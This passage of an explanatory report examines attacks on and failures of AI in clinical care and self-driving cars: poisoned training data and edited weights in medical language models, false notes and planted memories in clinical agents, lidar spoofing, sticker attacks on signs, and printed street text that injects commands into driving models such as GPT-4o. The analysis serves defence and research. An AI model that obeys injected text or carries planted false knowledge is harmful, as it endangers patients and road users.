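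The defence can also remove good advice from the record when the checking model fails to recognise it as correct. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen answered 37% correctly on its own and 83% when given a correct note from an expert. With the defence on, accuracy fell to 52% because the checker removed many of the correct notes. In a hospital, the defence might remove a specialist's opinion in the cases where it would most improve the model's diagnosis.

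A persistent attacker can also get past the defence more often than the table shows. When attackers saw each answer and could rewrite the false passage up to five times, they succeeded in 27 to 35% of cases, compared with 54 to 84% without the defence. Real attackers would rarely see the answer, but an insider might. The defence also relies on the findings being correct. If someone changes a blood test result, every judgement that fits the false result will pass the check.

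### Poisoned medical knowledge

Language models learn much of their medicine from text that developers collect from the internet, and nobody checks most of it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with misinformation about vaccines. This was one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

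The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, as the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also reports. A test can miss the damage when few of its questions cover the poisoned subject. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about vaccines, and a clean model answers 80% of all questions correctly. If poisoning makes the model get five more vaccine questions wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. The standard error on such a test is about 1.3 points, so the difference looks like chance. A longer general test would help only a little, because testers need many questions about the poisoned subject and do not know which subject that is.

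Doctors would have trouble noticing that a model had learned something false, because it works normally on other subjects and a second copy gives the same wrong answer. False documents in a reference collection are easier to deal with, because someone who finds them can delete them that day. The developer may have to retrain the model to remove false knowledge from it.

Alber and colleagues found a partial remedy that does not require knowing what was poisoned. They checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful answers, but 18.7% of the answers it flagged were harmless. The method works only for claims that the database covers, so it may wrongly flag new treatments.

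Someone with access to the finished model can manipulate it more precisely. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its internal values, while preserving its performance on other medical tasks. They confirmed the effect with 1,025 false facts. An attacker would have to break into a company's servers to alter a model that runs there, but could alter a freely available model and offer the altered copy for download.

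An agent that keeps a memory across patients can also spread false information from one patient's record to the care of others. Suppose a false note says that a certain warning sign is harmless, and the agent saves this as a general lesson. It may then apply the lesson to later patients whose own records are accurate. If the lesson is relevant to 30 patients a week and the agent follows it in a third of those cases, it will have misjudged 80 patients after eight weeks. Its notes on those patients may then seem to confirm the lesson. To fix the problem, the hospital would have to delete the original note, clear the agent's memory and recheck all 80 patients.

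No experiment has yet measured how planted memories would affect AI agents in a hospital, but such memories have already misled cryptocurrency agents. Wang and Saxena argue that the weaknesses they found in trading agents recur in clinical ones. An agent that keeps no memory between patients avoids the problem, but it also cannot learn from its mistakes.

### Who could carry out these attacks, and why

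Most of the experiments begin after the attacker has gained access, though gaining it may be the hardest part in practice. The table lists what each attack needs. The last two columns rely partly on judgement because no one has measured them.

| Attack | Access needed | Who might gain | Patients at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender alters an image | None beyond the right to submit it | A clinic that bills an insurer | One per image |
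| Outsider alters a scan or video | The hospital's network or an outside supplier | A blackmailer or a hostile state | One per scan or operation |
| Hidden text in a patient's message | The patient's browser or app | Someone selling a product | Everyone using the compromised software |
| False document | A source that the model searches | A seller or a saboteur | Everyone whose case leads to the document |
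| Poisoned training data | Websites that a developer collects from | A propagandist | Everyone whose care involves the model |

Dishonest billing is the most plausible motive for altering images, because the sender already has access and earns money from each success. Outsiders have less reason to alter a diagnosis, though Clusmann and colleagues list blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers. A criminal who can get into a hospital's network can already lock its files and demand a ransom, which is simpler than making convincing changes to scans. Attackers could also steal data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, warns that injected instructions could make a poorly secured model disclose confidential patient records.

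Attacks through text seem more likely to be commercial manipulation than sabotage. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested 12 situations, and in five of them the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng, a food supplement. The model did so in all 45 attacked conversations, and in 41 it repeated the recommendation later. A company that sells supplements has a financial reason to attempt this, and companies already try to appear high in search results for the same reason. Most of its customers would lose only money, but a patient with cancer or internal bleeding might delay treatment that could have saved their life.

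Poisoning training data requires the least access to hospitals, but it also gives the attacker the least control over the outcome. The developer may filter out the false articles, and a model trained on them could take months or years to reach any doctor. This method would be useless for targeting a particular patient, but it would suit someone who wants to spread a general belief, such as distrust of vaccines.

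Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found sophisticated adversarial attacks in health care, although simpler manipulation of billing records was very common. No confirmed public case of such an attack changing a real patient's diagnosis has emerged since. This may be partly because doctors still make most decisions, so an attacker has to fool a person as well as the model, though reviewers also miss errors. Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Unlike the owner of an emptied bank account, a patient with a missed tumour has no reason to suspect tampering. Unless the hospital had kept a digital fingerprint or an untouched copy of the original scan, its investigators would probably record an ordinary misdiagnosis.

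## Clinical errors without an attacker, and why reviewers miss them

A clinical agent can harm a patient even when nobody has tampered with its inputs. It may treat an emergency as routine, overlook a finding on a scan, put something in a note that nobody said, or renew a drug the patient should stop taking. A clinician who reviews its work will catch some of these mistakes. But wrong advice also leads clinicians to abandon correct answers, and reviewers often see only the information the agent collected.

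### Emergencies rated as less urgent

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public triage advice, meaning advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The user decides whether to go to hospital, so it is not an autonomous agent, but no clinician checks the advice first.

The Mount Sinai-led study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers in total. For each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

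In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 33 of 64 answers (52%), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The model detected that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, it never rated the urgency too low. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

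Extra information sometimes made the answers worse. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers to a man with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 answers given after the researchers added normal test results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same scenarios to six other models. These models rated the emergencies too low in 8 of 48 answers (17%), always in the asthma case without test results. ChatGPT Health made one error in four on the basic versions, so the gap between the products is much smaller than a comparison of 17% with 52% suggests.

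The required answer format also affects the results. In a separate asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. On the original emergencies, free text instead raised the six models' error rate to 50%. All of those errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counts as too slow on the four-level scale. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI also objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product.

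The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real users' emergencies. The asthma error is more worrying because other models made it too. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

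### What a test on scenarios leaves out

Agents have also done very well on scenarios. In a trial that Google researchers published in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios. In each one, they consulted by text chat with both AMIE, a research system built on a language model, and one of 20 primary-care physicians. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. The physicians were at some disadvantage because few of them normally see patients by text chat, but the result is still meaningful evidence of AMIE's medical reasoning and communication.

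A test of 159 scenarios cannot show that serious errors are rare enough. An agent that makes a serious error in 0.1% of cases would still have an 85% chance of completing all 159 without one. Even a perfect record would only support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 2%.

Scenarios also supply facts that a real patient might leave out. Those in the Mount Sinai test state exactly how long symptoms have lasted and how often the patient has used an inhaler, so the writer has already gathered much of the information needed for triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that real users would probably get worse results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask a real patient follow-up questions, which it was not allowed to do in the test. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to study real patients and follow them long enough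 to see what happened after the advice.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented trial of a clinical agent on real patients is in Utah. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either proposes a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. In the first phase, which was still running in August, a doctor had to approve every renewal. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

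Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI proposed a renewal and the first doctor agreed | 65 to 66 |
| AI proposed a renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 6 to 7 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with that | 19 |
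| AI passed the case to a doctor, who found this overcautious | 9 |

A second doctor usually thought the first had been too careful, and only about 2 of the 100 requests led to a proposed renewal that neither doctor approved. A renewal is not dangerous just because a doctor wants another blood test, and in the analyses that Doctronic gave the state, the reported disagreements carried minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But without a doctor's approval step, the pharmacy would have received all of these renewals.

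The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, though the state has since begun an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But measuring agreement cannot reveal mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a drug from another clinic, neither the AI nor the reviewer will know about any interaction with it. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list stricter requirements for such access among later improvements.

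After about three months, the same office wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The benefit could be considerable, because patients can die when they run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication, and says this is partly because prescriptions are hard to get.

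The planned review is too small to reliably find a rare error. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors checking renewals for the first 250 patients before the drug goes out and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first 250 would include no such error 78% of the time, and the full 1,250 would include none 29% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first 250 applies to each class of drug, which would increase the total without strengthening the test for any one class.

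A later Utah pilot goes further because the agent starts new treatment. Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels on October 5, 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. From patient 101 onwards, the agent is fully autonomous and sends prescriptions itself. A physician checks each prescription for the next 400 patients in a weekly review, then at least 10% of prescriptions once a month after that.

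A mistake with an acne cream usually causes only redness or peeling. But Utah has approved a similar reduction in review for August AI, which will refill drugs for long-term conditions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). With these drugs, a monthly check could come weeks after a patient started taking a refill that no longer suited them.

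### How one wrong sentence spreads through a record

An error in a medical note can stay in the patient's record long after the visit. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes them as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine. Doctors like them because they reduce paperwork, but insurers and regulators worry that they may raise bills by recording more diagnoses.

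Suppose a doctor tells a patient with diabetes, "We'll check your kidneys before the next renewal." The scribe writes that kidney function was checked and is normal. The doctor, at the end of a long clinic, signs the note. Two months later, a renewal agent looks for a recent kidney result, finds the scribe's sentence and renews metformin, a diabetes drug that can build up dangerously when the kidneys fail. It records "Renewed, kidney function normal." A specialist then copies this into a letter.

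The record now contains three statements that the patient's kidneys are healthy. They look like separate confirmations, but all come from one misheard remark, and nobody has tested the patient's kidney function. A reviewer who compares the agent's decision with the record will find that they match. The reviewer would learn that no test was done only by looking for the laboratory result.

Copying also makes the error hard to remove. Even if the first doctor corrects the original note, the renewal entry and the specialist's letter still contain the error, and another hospital may already have a copy. If each later clinician has a 10% chance of noticing the false statement, there is a 59% chance that nobody has noticed it after five visits.

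This example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often such errors occur with agents that both read and write records. But each step is ordinary. Clinicians copied errors from note to note long before AI, and a renewal agent with access to the record is safer in most cases than one that relies on the patient's memory. The danger is greatest when the agent gives a sentence in a note the same weight as a test result.

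### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is largely a problem of attention, according to research by Parasuraman and Manzey that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. A reviewer who has approved a hundred correct renewals in a row has some reason to spend less time on the next one, which may look just like the others even if it is wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI advice changes doctors' answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

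The results are much worse for the questions that CORA got wrong, which account for 92 of the 736 decisions, as calculated from the published counts. The physicians answered 48 of these 92 correctly on their own, but only 31 (34%) after seeing CORA's advice.

Physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. They were not accepting everything, and Chanda and colleagues describe their reliance as discriminating. But checking the sources, as a careful reviewer should, did not protect them when a source only seemed to support the wrong answer.

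Doctors are more sceptical of advice that comes without reasons, according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026). In one of its examples, a language model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure. Fluid helps in many cases of kidney injury but can overload a failing heart. A doctor would probably reject this advice without reasons, but the dermatology results suggest that the same doctor would be more likely to accept it if it cited a real guideline on kidney injury. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

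Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, produced much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer made the pathologist's judgement worse in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%.

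These percentages depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. In the lung trial, it was wrong in only 120 assessments, so the 12 harmful cases are about 10% of those where harm was possible. In the dermatology study, physicians dropped a correct answer in 17 of the 92 cases with wrong advice, or 18%. A more accurate agent therefore causes fewer errors in total, but its reviewers may be little better at catching the ones that remain.

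Some trials raise the question of whether a human reviewer helps at all. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI did better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A reviewer who doesn't improve the average score may still be worth having if they stop an occasional fatal overdose, but trials of this size contain too few such cases to show whether they do.

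### Scattered errors and the missing alarm

As an illustration, suppose a hospital group's agent handles 10,000 encounters a day and makes a serious error in 0.1% of them, or 10 a day. If reviewers check every case and catch 70% of the errors, 3 a day get through. If 50 such groups use the same model, 150 errors a day get through across all of them.

| Review | Errors missed per day, one group | Errors missed per day, 50 groups |
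|---|---|---|
| Every case, reviewers catch 70% | 3 | 150 |
| Every case, reviewers catch 34% | 6.6 | 330 |
| 10% of cases, reviewers catch 70% | 9.3 | 465 |

The second row uses the share of questions that the dermatologists got right when CORA was wrong. Those were difficult exam questions, so the figure may be too pessimistic for routine work. The last row resembles the later stages of the Utah pilots. Reviewing one case in ten instead of every case triples the missed errors, and even the errors that reviewers find may already have reached the patient.

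Hardly anyone would notice 3 errors a day. If 500 clinicians share the 10,000 daily encounters, each will see an error about every five and a half months. Most will have no reason to connect it with a colleague's case. The patients were already ill, so an asthma death after poor triage may appear in the records simply as a death from asthma.

Counting errors within one group would not help much at first. Suppose 20 serious errors a day already happen there for other reasons. That number varies by chance by about 4 or 5 in either direction, so an extra 3 would be hard to notice. Across all 50 groups, the usual number would be 1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an extra 150 would stand out on the first day. The hospitals could easily detect the harm if they combined their data promptly and recorded each error as an error, but both conditions are hard to meet.

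A market crash is easier to detect because thousands of people watch the same price. Exchanges also record every trade, so researchers could reconstruct the 2010 crash in detail. Medicine has no record as complete. American device makers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any deaths and serious injuries their products may have caused, but someone first has to suspect the device. It is also unclear whether a renewal agent counts as a device. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA took no position on the Doctronic programme and considered the matter outside its remit.

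The 150 errors would probably follow patterns. For example, patients with severe asthma who can still speak in full sentences might get the same bad advice at every hospital that uses the model. Such a pattern is easier to find than unrelated mistakes if each record includes the model and version that gave the advice.

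## Attacks on what a self-driving vehicle perceives

A self-driving car brakes and steers based on its sensor data, so an attacker who alters that data could cause a crash without touching the car. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a laser scanner on a car travelling at 60 km/h. They have also used a printed sign to make a small robot vehicle drive on when it should have stopped. But fooling a complete car is much harder than fooling one sensor or model. When researchers tried published sign attacks on four commercial cars, most of the attacks failed.

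### From a false reading to a dangerous manoeuvre

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a robotaxi. The cameras, lidar and radar each record the scene many times a second, and detection software searches every frame (one camera image or one lidar scan) for people and vehicles. Tracking software links the detections from successive frames into a single moving person. Some cars combine the data from their different sensors, a step called sensor fusion, before tracking, and others do it afterward. Prediction software then forecasts the pedestrian's path, the planner selects a braking maneuver, and the controller applies the brakes.

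A false reading causes harm only if it passes through all of these steps. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and worked out when an error passes from one step to the next. The table applies this analysis to two opposite aims.

| Step | To hide a real pedestrian | To invent an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and detection | Remove or disguise the pedestrian in the data | Add something that the software takes for an obstacle |
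| Tracking | Keep the pedestrian hidden in almost every frame, because tracking bridges short gaps | Keep the obstacle visible long enough to seem real |
| Sensor fusion | Fool the other sensors too, or the one that decides the result | The same |
| Prediction | Nothing more, because the software makes no forecast for a person it has not found | Put the obstacle in the car's path, or make it appear to be heading there |
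| Planning and braking | Continue until the car is too close to stop | Make the obstacle seem close enough to require braking or swerving |

Later steps in the driving software can also make a perception error worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is hard to create a false lidar object within five metres of a modern car. But an attacker might create a moving one further away, which the prediction software could then expect to cut in front of the car. In an experiment they describe, researchers placed objects around a parked car, and the driving software braked hard to give way to the parked car.

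Timing determines whether hiding a pedestrian leads to a collision. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 m

If the car fails to detect a pedestrian for one second, its stopping distance nearly doubles, increasing by 13.9 m to 30 m. The table shows what happens if the pedestrian is 25 m away when the car should have started braking.

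| Delay in detection | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | Stops 9 m short |
| 0.5 s | 23 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 1 s | 30 m | Hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 37 m | Hits the pedestrian at 43 km/h |
| 2 s | 44 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking |

An invented obstacle is usually less dangerous than a hidden one, but it can endanger people in the vehicle behind. Suppose a human driver is following 10 m behind the robotaxi at 50 km/h when it brakes at 6 m/s² for something that isn't there. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the two cars still collide, with a speed difference of about 22 km/h. The attacker can stop as soon as the braking begins, but would have to continue for much longer to hide a pedestrian.

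### Altered signs and the test on commercial cars

In the best-known attack on road signs, a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made an image classifier mistake it for a different sign chosen in advance. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2017) reports that this worked in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

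A classifier only has to name the sign in a picture, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a whole street scene, using a type of model called a detector. Within months, a reply appeared under the title *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but researchers soon developed attacks on detectors as well. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first success against a commercial car's sign reader, and said that the altered signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions.

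Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well such attacks work on cars in general by trying to hide signs from four popular models built in 2023 or 2024. They reproduced three published attacks in two versions each. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed-limit signs and one recognized both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They ran each three times.

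The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the attacks mostly on academic models.

This is partly because manufacturers keep their models secret. An attacker has to design the pattern on a public model and hope that the car's model makes the same mistake. Published success rates for this approach poorly predicted results on real cars. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the four cars, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

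Wang and colleagues also found that three of the cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

If a self-driving car remembers the signs it has detected, it is harder to hide a real sign from it but easier to fool it with a fake one. Suppose a car has ten chances to recognise a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign 90% of the time. If the ten results are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose a fake sign fools the car only 10% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and once is enough for the car to remember it. Successive frames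 look alike, so the real results are not independent, but memory still favours the fake sign. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less.

Memory cannot explain the whole result, though, because the attackers fooled a car that had a memory and never fooled the one without. The slow test speed may also have favoured the cars. They approached from about 50 m at 5 mph, which takes 22 seconds, whereas a car at 50 km/h covers the same distance in less than four. An attack at normal speed would need to hide the sign for much less time, so the attacks that failed in a car park would not necessarily fail on a road.

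Hiding a sign from the vehicle's software does not necessarily cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The systems in this test showed the sign to a driver, who could also see it through the windscreen. Many robotaxis use a detailed map, and according to Zhang and colleagues, a misread sign can lead to a traffic violation only if map data is absent. A permanent stop sign is therefore a poor target if it is on the map. Temporary signs at roadworks may be better targets because the map may not include them.

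### Objects that lidar adds or misses

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses in many directions and timing their echoes, as *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains. The measured points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so the round trip to an object 30 m away takes 200 billionths of a second. If a stronger false pulse arrives after 100 billionths, the lidar may report an object at 15 m instead.

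To add a fake car, the attacker has to time the false pulses precisely so the points form the right shape. Making a real car disappear takes less control. If the attacker floods the sensor with false pulses, the points that belonged to the car scatter at random, and the detection software no longer recognises the car's shape.

Most early studies tested only one old lidar, the VLP-16, and some found that 60 to 200 false points were enough to make detection software report an object that was not there. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared nine lidars and found that the VLP-16 was the only one into which they could inject a shape of their choice. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when a false echo should arrive. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a pattern that the lidar can recognise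 when they return. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with one another, but the features also make spoofing harder.

These features protect much better against attacks that add fake objects than against attacks that hide real ones. Sato and colleagues found a way to hide objects without knowing the pulse timing. It could erase more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars, although pulse fingerprinting greatly reduced the effect.

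Those experiments took place at short range. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes tests the same group ran on moving cars two years later. On a private road, the researchers drove a car with a newer lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in 96 to 100% of cases at every distance from 70 m down to 20 m. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in 76 to 100% of cases at those distances.

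At that speed, the car takes three seconds to travel the 50 m. The study gives a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At the more cautious deceleration of 6 m/s² used above, the car would need 23 m. If it first detected a pedestrian in its path at 20 m and braked at once, it would hit them at 22 km/h. A half-second delay in braking would raise the impact speed to 42 km/h.

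The group developed a stronger attack against lidars with pulse fingerprinting. At 60 km/h it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m, but in only 50% of cases between 20 and 30 m. The 50% figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases at the same distance with no attack. The car would therefore have had some chance to react late, though an ordinary detection failure could still have prevented it from reacting.

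The group also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. Normally, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable model of a large car. Under attack, it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall appeared in the vehicle's lidar data while it was moving at 15 km/h. It stopped and did not move again while the attack continued.

This is the most direct evidence that a lidar attack can cause a collision, but it comes from two separate experiments. The car travelling at 60 km/h carried a lidar but was not controlled by driving software, and the vehicle that crashed was moving at walking pace with an older type of lidar. The effects would probably combine, as Sato and colleagues argue, but they had no site where they could safely test this.

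Software should be able to detect that the sensor is being flooded, because the scattered points form an unusual pattern, but detecting the attack does not reveal where the missing pedestrian is. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the flooded point cloud as almost random noise and says that no existing countermeasure reliably prevents the car from missing pedestrians. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the fuller signal the sensor receives before calculating the points. Until such a method works reliably, a car that detects the attack has to rely on its other sensors or slow down.

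False lidar points can also make a car misjudge its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each new scan to earlier ones or to a map, so false points can shift the match and make the car drift out of its lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) showed that this can work even in cities, where the many walls and corners had protected cars from earlier attacks. The paper also presents a defence that uses the motion sensors already in the vehicle. If the lidar match implies that the car jumped half a metre sideways in a tenth of a second, but the motion sensors registered no such movement, the car can reject the lidar's estimate.

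### When several sensors help

If an attacker hides a pedestrian only from the lidar, a camera may still detect the pedestrian. Whether the car brakes depends on how its software resolves the conflicting sensor data.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar in 96% of cases, while the camera independently misses 5% of pedestrians. In a separate attack, the lidar always reports an invented obstacle, which the camera confirms by mistake 1% of the time. Two simple rules give opposite results:

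| Rule | Car misses the hidden pedestrian | Car brakes for the invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports something | 4.8% | 100% |
| Brake only if both sensors agree | 96.2% | 1% |

Real fusion software combines the evidence in more complicated ways but faces the same trade-off. A car that acts on a warning from any one sensor is hard to blind but easy to stop. If the software instead requires sensors to agree, the car ignores more false alarms but is easier to blind. The benefit also depends on conditions. If darkness or glare makes the camera miss half of all pedestrians, the 4.8% rises to 48%.

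An attacker can also fool several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which both camera and lidar detection missed a specially shaped physical object. Adding a second sensor does not help much if the same object can deceive both. In another attack, Hallyburton and colleagues manipulated only the lidar data but chose the geometry so that the false reading dominated the combined result.

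An attack on one sensor can also corrupt the data from another. The car moves during a lidar scan, so its software uses position data to correct the scan. Researchers have used false satellite-navigation signals to distort this correction, giving the car a wrong point cloud without attacking the lidar itself. However, Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, because the attacker would need to see the victim's lidar data.

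Few researchers have tested sensor fusion against attacks, so it is hard to say how much protection it gives overall. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only four were tested on a system with sensor fusion. High success rates for the other 55 are weak evidence that they would work on a robotaxi that combines cameras, radar and lidar. Sato and colleagues consider fusion far from a sufficient defence because driverless cars depend so heavily on lidar. Their crash test does not show whether they are right, since the vehicle used lidar to detect obstacles. They acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

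### Text that a driving model obeys

Some newer driving systems replace part of the chain with a vision-language model. The model receives camera images and a written description of its task, reasons about the scene in words, and gives a command such as "stop" or "turn left". Developers hope its general knowledge will help in rare situations for which they have little training data. But the model has to read signs to drive, so it cannot ignore all text. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection by placing text in the street, much as the researchers in the cancer study hid instructions in medical images.

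Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this in *CHAI* (2025) with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. They designed signs on one set of street images and tried them on new images, using a research driving system called DriveLM. They then printed signs and placed them near a small robot vehicle while another vehicle blocked its way. The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted.

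| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| New street images | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot vehicle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88 to 93% |
| Robot vehicle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42 to 54% |

InternVL2.5 was often wrong without any attack, so the sign affected it less than the last column suggests. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, making a model better at reading street signs could also make it easier to mislead, unless it learns which signs to trust.

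In this attack, unlike one on lidar, the model perceived the danger correctly but made the wrong decision. GPT-4o's explanations identified the vehicle ahead and stated that driving forward might cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. Better obstacle detection would therefore not have helped. A separate emergency brake that responds to any obstacle in the path, regardless of the language model's output, might have prevented the collision.

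The attack worked only with certain signs, which the researchers had to search for. In two examples with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to go and correctly stopped. The researchers also assumed that an attacker knows the model's task instructions and can test many signs on the same model beforehand. Those assumptions are realistic for a system built on a public model, but much less so for one that a manufacturer keeps private. Neither model was specially trained for driving, and both are old as of late 2026. The study therefore demonstrates a weakness in this type of design, but it does not show that the robotaxis now on the road share it.

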